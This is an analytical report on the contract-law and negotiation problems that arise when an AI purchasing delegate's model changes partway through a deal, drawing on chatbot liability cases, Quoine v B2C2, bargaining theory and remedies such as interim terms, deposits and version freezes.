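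> From today, our purchasing assistant can no longer make or accept offers for us. Please send any new proposals to our purchasing manager. Our offer to buy 1,000 sensors at $46 each remains open until the date we gave you.

The first sentence removes the seller's reason to rely on the delegate. The last sentence keeps the seller from assuming that the offer has ended too. If the manufacturer wants to withdraw the offer and the law allows it, the manufacturer should replace the last sentence with a statement that the offer is withdrawn.

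A credential could give the seller notice automatically. If the seller's system can check whether the delegate's grant is still active, and the two companies have agreed that it will do so, a seller that skips the check would find it hard to claim it reasonably believed the delegate still had authority. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that providers of purchasing agents consider protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority to merchants.

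### Blaming the chatbot

A company that doesn't want to honor its AI's promise may argue that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada made this argument after its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the correct rule, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

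In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

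The tribunal in *Moffatt* decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, not contract, though people often cite it as holding a company to its chatbot's promise. The sensor seller could therefore have a claim even when there is no offer to accept. If the new version wrongly tells the seller that the manufacturer has approved a larger order, and the seller turns away another buyer, the seller might claim for its loss. It would first have to show that the manufacturer owed it a duty of care. The tribunal found that a company owed such a duty to a consumer, but a court might expect two businesses to look after themselves.

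A German court has also rejected the idea that a chatbot is a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which a medical practice's chatbot wrongly described two doctors as specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who run the company, responsible under unfair competition law, but allowed an appeal. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. But a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability or other people's share of the fault.

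The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached what looks like the opposite result around the start of 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised to pay a user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that an AI system can't make binding promises independently, and that the developer hadn't authorized this one to make promises on its behalf. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the case to mean that an AI system can't act as an agent or representative.

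That would help the manufacturer only if a court ignored the lack of authorization in the Hangzhou case. The developer in that case had released a general question-answering chatbot, whereas the manufacturer told its delegate to make offers up to $50. None of these cases involved a promise by one model version that a later version denied. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* didn't either. It concerned whether an AI shopping agent had accessed a retailer's computers unlawfully, and the court did not rule out contract claims, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

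### Whose mistake, and who knew?

The manufacturer could instead claim that the offer was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this defense in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed those orders. The program stopped, and the supply of orders ran down over six days.

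B2C2, a trading firm, used software written by its director, Maxime Boonen. He had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, in case Quoine's exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from. When the orders ran out, Quoine's system calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

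The court ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim by four votes to one. A mistake makes a contract void at common law only if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside in equity if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority held that Quoine's customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but that they weren't mistaken about a term, because both programs had traded exactly as designed.

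The majority also considered whose knowledge would have counted. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price and had set the price to exploit that, and found that he had not.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, calling computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 had shown the answer the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because nobody suggested that doing so would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

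The manufacturer would have little chance of escaping the $46 offer on either approach. The old version's offer was deliberate, and the seller understood it. The manufacturer has reason to regret the offer if the new version would have opened at $43, but nobody made a mistake about the price.

Errors in a successor's notes are a harder case. Suppose the summary wrongly records a rival quote of $50, so the new version agrees to pay $49. That is a mistake about the circumstances, like the one in *Quoine*. The majority there cited an English case, *Statoil*, in which one company settled a claim using the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other company noticed and kept quiet, and the settlement still stood. The seller could therefore probably hold the manufacturer to $49 even if the seller knew the rival quote didn't exist, as long as it hadn't lied about it.

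A mistake in the price itself is different. If the new version offers $460 instead of $46 and a sales manager accepts, knowing it must be an error, there is no contract at common law. If the seller's own AI delegate accepts, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. The majority in *Quoine* relied on B2C2's program being deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the case doesn't settle how the rule applies to less predictable AI, the subject of *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*. The engineers who trained the seller's model know nothing about this sale, and the operator may have written only general instructions. The majority also counted what the person running a program learned before the contract, which would cover a sales manager who saw the $460 offer and let her delegate accept it. If nobody saw the offer, Mance's test would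 protect the manufacturer better.

### Reserving the right to correct errors

Quoine had published a document on its website stating that it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the document never became part of its contract with B2C2. Quoine's terms let it change the rules, but users still needed a reasonable way to learn of a change, and the document looked like an ordinary list of risks. The same reasoning suggests that a line on an operator's status page wouldn't be adequate notice to the seller that a delegate had lost its authority. The court added that the clause wouldn't have covered these trades even if it had been in the contract, because it applied only when the system produced a price the user hadn't intended. Air Canada's argument from its contract terms also failed, because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

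The manufacturer should therefore put any such term in the offer itself. It could reserve the right to correct an obvious error in price or quantity before the seller ships. A wider term, such as "subject to approval by our purchasing manager", would probably mean the message wasn't an offer. Such wording would avoid most of these problems, but the seller would have less reason to hold the sensors or give its best price.

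### Who should pay for an unannounced update?

The most expensive outcome is probably a double purchase. Suppose the new version doesn't know about the open offer and buys 1,000 sensors from a second seller for $45 each on day 11. When the first seller accepts on day 12, the manufacturer owes $91,000 for 2,000 sensors. The manufacturer's gateway could block the second order, but it couldn't prevent the first seller from forming a contract by accepting the offer.

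The manufacturer should arguably bear the loss because it chose to use a delegate, set the limits and would have kept any savings. The seller did nothing wrong and couldn't see the update. Some US consumer payment rules have a similar effect. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent payment credentials authorized its transfers, even those the consumer didn't intend. Credit card users have more protection, because they can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

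The opposing argument is that the manufacturer had no warning and couldn't have tested the new version. Making the manufacturer pay gives the companies that control updates little reason to be careful.

| Party | Control over the update | Notice | Ability to insure or spread the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Chooses the service and sets the limits | Only what the operator passes on | Knows what the order is worth, but has few purchases to spread a loss over |
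| Operator | Chooses the model name, runs the tests and usually controls the memory | Receives the provider's announcements, but may miss silent changes | Can spread the loss over all its customers |
| Provider | Makes the change | Full | Has the most customers, but doesn't know what their delegates have promised |
| Seller | None | Usually none | Can ask for confirmation, which slows every deal |

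On these grounds, the manufacturer should pay the seller, then recover the loss from the operator if the operator knew about the update and neither tested it nor passed on the news. The case against the operator is stronger if compaction caused the loss, unless the provider runs the harness. The provider should pay when it breaks its own promise, such as one to keep the weights behind a snapshot fixed. The seller should bear a loss only when it knew, or had good reason to know, that something had gone wrong.

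Contracts might divide the loss differently. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies offering purchasing agents use their terms to disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and merchants. A court might hold that a disclaimer putting the whole loss on the user is unconscionable and refuse to enforce it, but a business customer would probably have a harder time arguing this than a consumer would.

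Operators can also reasonably object to unlimited liability. If an operator charges $100 per mandate, one unwanted purchase of $45,000 would cancel out the fees from 450 mandates. Insurance could help, but an insurer would worry that one bad update might affect all 200 of the operator's delegates on the same day. A likely compromise is to cap the operator's liability, perhaps at a higher amount for changes it knew about and didn't test.

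## Changing the negotiator as a way to take back concessions

Much of what negotiators agree on along the way never becomes a binding offer. Suppose that on day 5 the sensor delegate writes, without making a formal offer, that $46 looks fine if the seller can deliver two weeks early. The seller moves another customer's order to make room. On day 8 the model changes, and the new version writes that there is no agreement on price and asks to discuss $42. The manufacturer has probably broken no contract. But the seller has already rearranged its production, so it may accept $42 rather than lose the sale, which would save the manufacturer $4,000.

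This could be an accident, since compaction or a poor handover can easily lose a sentence like that, but a manufacturer could also do it on purpose. Companies and governments can do the same with human negotiators by sending a newcomer who says her predecessor went too far.

### How the tactic works with people

Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation guide *Getting to Yes* (1981) describes a similar tactic called ambiguous authority. One side lets the other believe its negotiator can settle the deal. After both have made concessions, the negotiator announces that somebody else has to approve the result, and that person asks for more. Fisher and Ury advise asking at the start how much authority the other negotiator has. If the other side can still change the deal, they advise treating it as a draft that both sides can change.

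A replacement can be more convincing than an absent boss because she may be sincere. She didn't make the concession and may not know what her side got for it.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why a principal might want to bargain through an agent. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the directors who set that limit can't meet again for months. A seller who knows this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, even if the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The limit helps the buyer because the agent has no power to raise the offer.

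Replacing the agent serves the opposite purpose of escaping a position the agent has already taken. Schelling lists several rules that affect bargaining, including whether there is a penalty for withdrawing an offer after the other side accepts it, or for hiring an agent to make insincere offers that test the other side. Without such penalties, the buyer can use the delegate's message on day 5 to learn that the seller would accept $46 and deliver early, then have the new version start bargaining from there.

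The tactic also hurts the manufacturer. If the seller knows that next week's version may take a different position, the seller has less reason to believe this week's refusal to go above $46.

### A consultant and a new government

In April 1963 San Antonio Machine & Supply began negotiating a contract with the United Steelworkers. Both sides were optimistic until May 16, when a newly hired management consultant, Clifford Shawd, joined the company's team. He said that some of their tentative agreements might need another look because of administrative costs. A week later the company presented a new contract. When the union's negotiator asked whether the company was withdrawing the tentative agreements, Shawd said it was withdrawing all of them. Under the new draft, for instance, a worker moved temporarily to a better-paid job would get the higher rate after two hours, instead of after 30 minutes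 as under the old terms.

The union was on strike from May 27 until November. In *San Antonio Machine & Supply Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1966), the company argued that it couldn't have acted in bad faith by withdrawing agreements that were only tentative. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit disagreed. Judge Thornberry wrote that different rules determine whether two sides have a contract and whether they bargained in good faith. The court upheld an order to reinstate the strikers with back pay.

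Shawd joined the company's team rather than replacing it. The company's president stayed in the negotiations, so the company could hardly claim not to know what it had agreed to. The court didn't find that the company had hired Shawd as a ploy, and his worry about costs may have been genuine. It could rule for the union without settling either point because American employers have a statutory duty to bargain in good faith with unions. US law generally imposes no such duty on two companies discussing a sale unless they have agreed to one.

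The talks on restoring the 2015 Iran nuclear deal involved a more complete change of negotiators. Iran and six world powers held six rounds between April and June 2021. Ebrahim Raisi then became president, and the talks resumed in late November with a new Iranian team. US and European diplomats complained that the new team had walked back its predecessors' compromises, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Part 2* (2021). In a State Department (2021) briefing, a senior US official said Iran had kept every concession the other countries had made and then asked for more.

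An Iranian official replied that the earlier rounds had produced "drafts", not "agreements", and that the new proposals built on those drafts. He cited the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. On December 17 a European diplomat told reporters that the latest progress had only brought the talks a little closer to where they had been in June, according to Axios' *European negotiators warn "end of the road" is near* (2021).

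Iran had an obvious innocent reason to change its negotiating team, because it had a new president. USIP notes that the new lead negotiator, Ali Bagheri Kani, had long criticized the 2015 deal, so his objections were presumably sincere. The other countries still lost much of what they thought they had won.

The American complaint does suggest a useful test. A newcomer who honestly believes that everything is still open should be willing to reopen both sides' concessions. Withdrawing only her own side's is more suspicious. In the sensor purchase, the seller could ask whether the new version still holds the seller to delivery two weeks early. If the new version does so while denying the $46, the seller has good reason to object.

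This test is weaker for an AI delegate than for a person. A compaction summary could easily keep "seller can deliver two weeks early" and drop "we said $46 was fine". The result would look exactly like the tactic, though nobody intended it.

Experiments are little help in judging motives. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes one by Glozman and colleagues, who gave some participants an incentive to avoid reaching a deal. These "false negotiators" dragged out the process and made irrelevant statements. But the experiment studied people who hid their aims, not people who took over from another negotiator. The tactic depends on counterparties forgiving a newcomer more readily than the person who made the promise, and the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

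### Why a model update is a convenient excuse

Replacing a human negotiator takes some effort, because the company has to find someone, brief her, and explain the change to the other side and perhaps to the person she replaced. Replacing a model takes almost no effort, and a manufacturer whose delegate runs on an alias like `chat-latest` would often have a real update to cite as the reason.

The manufacturer could use an update in at least three ways:

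- It could switch models soon after the seller makes a concession, hoping that the next version will bargain harder.
- It could wait for a routine update and then tell the new version to treat the price as open.
- It could blame an update that never happened.

The operator could also privately test several model versions on the transcript and pick one that treats "$46 looks fine" as a polite remark rather than an agreement.

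The seller would have trouble telling any of these from an honest mistake. A log from the operator might prove that the model changed on day 8, but it wouldn't show why. Even the purchasing manager may not know the reason if he only asked the operator for better prices.

This report documents no case of a principal using a model update to take back concessions made by an AI delegate, so for now it should count as a risk rather than a known practice. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because a seller who believed the excuse wouldn't know there was anything to report.

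### What the excuse is worth

A simple repeated game shows how much damage the excuse could do. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the manufacturer buys from the same seller every month. Going back on a concession gains the manufacturer an amount *g* once. Keeping its word preserves the seller's trust, which is worth *v* in each later month through better prices and faster delivery. Each month counts δ times as much as the one before, perhaps because the two companies might stop doing business. If the seller never trusts the manufacturer again after a broken promise, the manufacturer loses

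δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ)

It therefore pays to keep the promise if

*g* ≤ δ*v*/(1 − δ)

With money measured in hundreds of dollars, *v* = 10 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 9/0.1 = 90, or $9,000. The manufacturer would gain $4,000 by forcing the price from $46 to $42, so *g* = 40. Because this is less than 90, the manufacturer keeps its word.

Now suppose the manufacturer blames an update, and the seller accepts the excuse with probability *q*. The manufacturer loses the seller's trust only if the seller rejects the excuse, so the condition becomes

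*g* ≤ (1 − *q*) × δ*v*/(1 − δ)

| Chance that the seller accepts the excuse | Largest gain at which keeping the promise still pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | $9,000 |
| 25% | $6,750 |
| 50% | $4,500 |
| 75% | $2,250 |
| 90% | $900 |

With a $4,000 gain, the manufacturer stops keeping its promise once the seller would accept the excuse more than about 56% of the time, even if nothing else about the relationship changes.

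The game probably exaggerates the danger in a long relationship, because a seller who hears the same excuse every few months will stop believing it. It also leaves out the manufacturer's conscience and the reactions of its other suppliers. But it probably understates the danger in a single purchase, because if the two companies never expect to deal again, the manufacturer has almost no future trust to lose, even if the seller sees through the excuse immediately.

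### Punishing the leader or the country

When a promise is broken, the seller has to decide whom to stop trusting. Countries face the same choice when another country breaks an agreement, and can blame either its leader or the whole nation. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, argue that blaming the leader often works better, and suggest the same reasoning applies to firms.

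In their model, the leaders of two countries repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In the numerical example, a country's payoff in a round is 4 if it alone cheats, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both cheat and 1 if it cooperates and the other cheats. After each round, the citizens can replace their leader at a cost *K*.

If a country that cheats once loses all future cooperation, both countries will cooperate as long as

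δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

If the punishment instead lasts only while the cheating leader stays in office, the citizens can end it by removing the leader. They will do so if *K* is low enough. The leader therefore risks losing the job, and the condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 3 + *w*)

where *w* is the value of holding office for one round. If *w* is 10, δ needs to be only about 0.09. Even leaders who care little about the future will then cooperate, because cheating would cost them their jobs.

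The argument fails for a model version, which has no salary or career to lose. If *w* is zero, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1, so punishing the version can't deter anyone who values next month even slightly less than this month.

Easy replacement then makes the problem worse. In McGillivray and Smith's model, a low *K* promotes cooperation because it makes the threat of removal believable. They also point out that citizens may want their leader to cheat, since they could collect the 4, replace the leader and go back to getting 3. In their example, citizens gain from this whenever *K* is less than 1, but the leader prevents it by refusing to sacrifice the job. A delegate doesn't protect the manufacturer from its own temptation in this way. With *K* close to zero, the manufacturer could cheat with one version after another and get almost 4 every round, as long as the seller gave each new version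 a fresh start.

Countries sometimes give a new leader a fresh start. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son's government money and trade, though McGillivray and Smith saw little sign that Jordan's policy had changed. Their evidence is mostly a formal model and examples like this one, so it supports a claim about governments' incentives better than one about how often they act this way.

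They also assume that each country has one leader who is clearly responsible. Responsibility for the sensor delegate is divided, but some of the people behind it have something to lose. An operator with 200 customers would suffer if sellers refused to deal with its delegates, and the manufacturer can dismiss the operator. A purchasing manager who personally confirms a price also has a reputation to protect. Punishing either could work somewhat as it does with leaders, although refusing to deal with the operator would also hurt its other 199 customers, who did nothing wrong.

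### Holding the manufacturer responsible

The simplest remedy is for the seller to count a broken promise against the manufacturer, whichever version broke it. In the game, this means never accepting an update as an excuse, which restores the full $9,000 penalty. The seller doesn't have to work out anyone's motives. The State Department official took a similar approach to Iran's uranium enrichment, declining to guess at the country's reasons and saying the buildup was unacceptable either way.

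This is hard on an honest manufacturer whose delegate makes mistakes. Suppose the delegate accidentally breaks a promise in 5% of months and the seller never forgives. The expected value of the future relationship falls from $9,000 to about $5,900, because an accident will eventually end it. If the seller forgave half of all breaches, the relationship would be worth about $7,200 to the honest manufacturer. But a dishonest manufacturer would then risk only half of that, about $3,600, to gain $4,000.

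The seller can do better by forgiving a manufacturer that repairs the damage. If the new version only forgot the $46, the manufacturer can confirm that price without giving up more than it had already agreed to. Repairing the damage is harder when the old version made the mistake. If the old version had misread a rival's quote and agreed to $49 when $46 was available, an honest manufacturer would have to pay $3,000 to keep the seller's trust.

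The remedy also depends on future business or on other sellers hearing about the breach. Schelling points out that a negotiator can pledge a reputation only if the relevant audience can see both the original position and the outcome. Most purchasing negotiations are private, so other sellers may see neither.

### Written terms and deposits

The seller can also ask both sides to write down what they have settled so far. The wording matters. In a dispute at the US National Park Service, the ground rules said that negotiators would initial each article they agreed on, but that no article would be binding until the right officials approved the whole contract. The negotiators initialed or signed six articles between 2000 and 2002. The agency's negotiator then tried to change at least two of them, arguing that the rule let either side reopen anything.

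In *Department of the Interior National Park Service Boston Support Office* (2003), administrative law judge Richard Pearson found from the agency's conduct as a whole that it had bargained in bad faith, though he also blamed the union for part of the breakdown. The same negotiator had initialed the articles and reopened them, so vague interim terms allow a reversal even when the negotiator stays the same.

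Interim terms for the sensors might read:

> The two sides have so far agreed on 1,000 sensors at $46 each, with delivery two weeks early. Neither side will reopen these points because of a change in its staff or software. If either side reopens one point for another reason, the other side may reopen the rest.

The last sentence makes it harder for the manufacturer to keep the early delivery while taking back the price. It also makes it harder for an honest manufacturer to correct its delegate's mistakes. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by giving the purchasing manager one working day to check the terms before they take effect, but that slows the negotiation and takes up some of the time the delegate was supposed to save. If the seller wants the terms to be legally binding and not just clear, both sides need to say so.

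A deposit gives the manufacturer money to lose if it breaks the agreed terms. Schelling notes that negotiators once exchanged hostages for a similar purpose. Suppose the seller would accept an update as an excuse 90% of the time, so the manufacturer risks only $900 of future value by breaking its promise. If it also forfeited a $3,100 deposit, breaking the promise would cost it $4,000 in total and would no longer be profitable.

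An honest manufacturer with a 5% chance of an accidental breach would expect to lose $155 per purchase, plus the use of the money while a third party holds it. That is tolerable on a $46,000 order. The bigger worry is that a seller might provoke or invent a breach to collect the deposit. To prevent this, the companies would have to tie forfeiture to something a third party can check, such as a message proposing less than the written price, and allow time to withdraw the message.

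The companies could also reduce the gain from taking back a concession. Schelling recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much on the other's good faith. If the manufacturer bought the sensors in ten lots of 100, forcing the price down by $4 per sensor on one lot would gain it only $400, less than the $900 it would risk even with a very forgiving seller. Buying in lots would cost an honest manufacturer extra shipping and perhaps some of its volume discount.

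### Notice and a freeze on versions

If the manufacturer announces an update in advance, the seller can ask the purchasing manager to confirm every settled point before the switch. The seller would then have much less reason to believe that the update caused a misunderstanding. Advance notice also makes it harder for the manufacturer to invent an update after a dispute has started. But it doesn't prevent a reversal, since a dishonest manufacturer can also give notice.

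This rule would sometimes make honest manufacturers look dishonest. If the provider changes the model silently, or the operator doesn't tell the manufacturer about the change, the manufacturer can't warn the seller and will later seem to be making excuses. A seller who gets notice also knows when to test the new version, which may be easier to pressure.

Both companies can go further by agreeing to freeze their model versions, instructions and memory settings until the talks end, so that neither can plausibly blame a planned update. The freeze is little burden for a 30-day purchase on a pinned snapshot, though the seller would mostly have to trust the manufacturer's word that nothing had changed.

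A freeze harms an honest manufacturer most when the frozen version makes mistakes. If the delegate starts revealing its price limit on day 6, the manufacturer would have to keep using it, break the freeze or have a person take over. The agreement should therefore let a person take over at any time and let the operator make urgent security repairs, with the settled terms staying in place after either change. The manufacturer could then fix a faulty delegate on day 6 but would still owe the seller an answer at $46.
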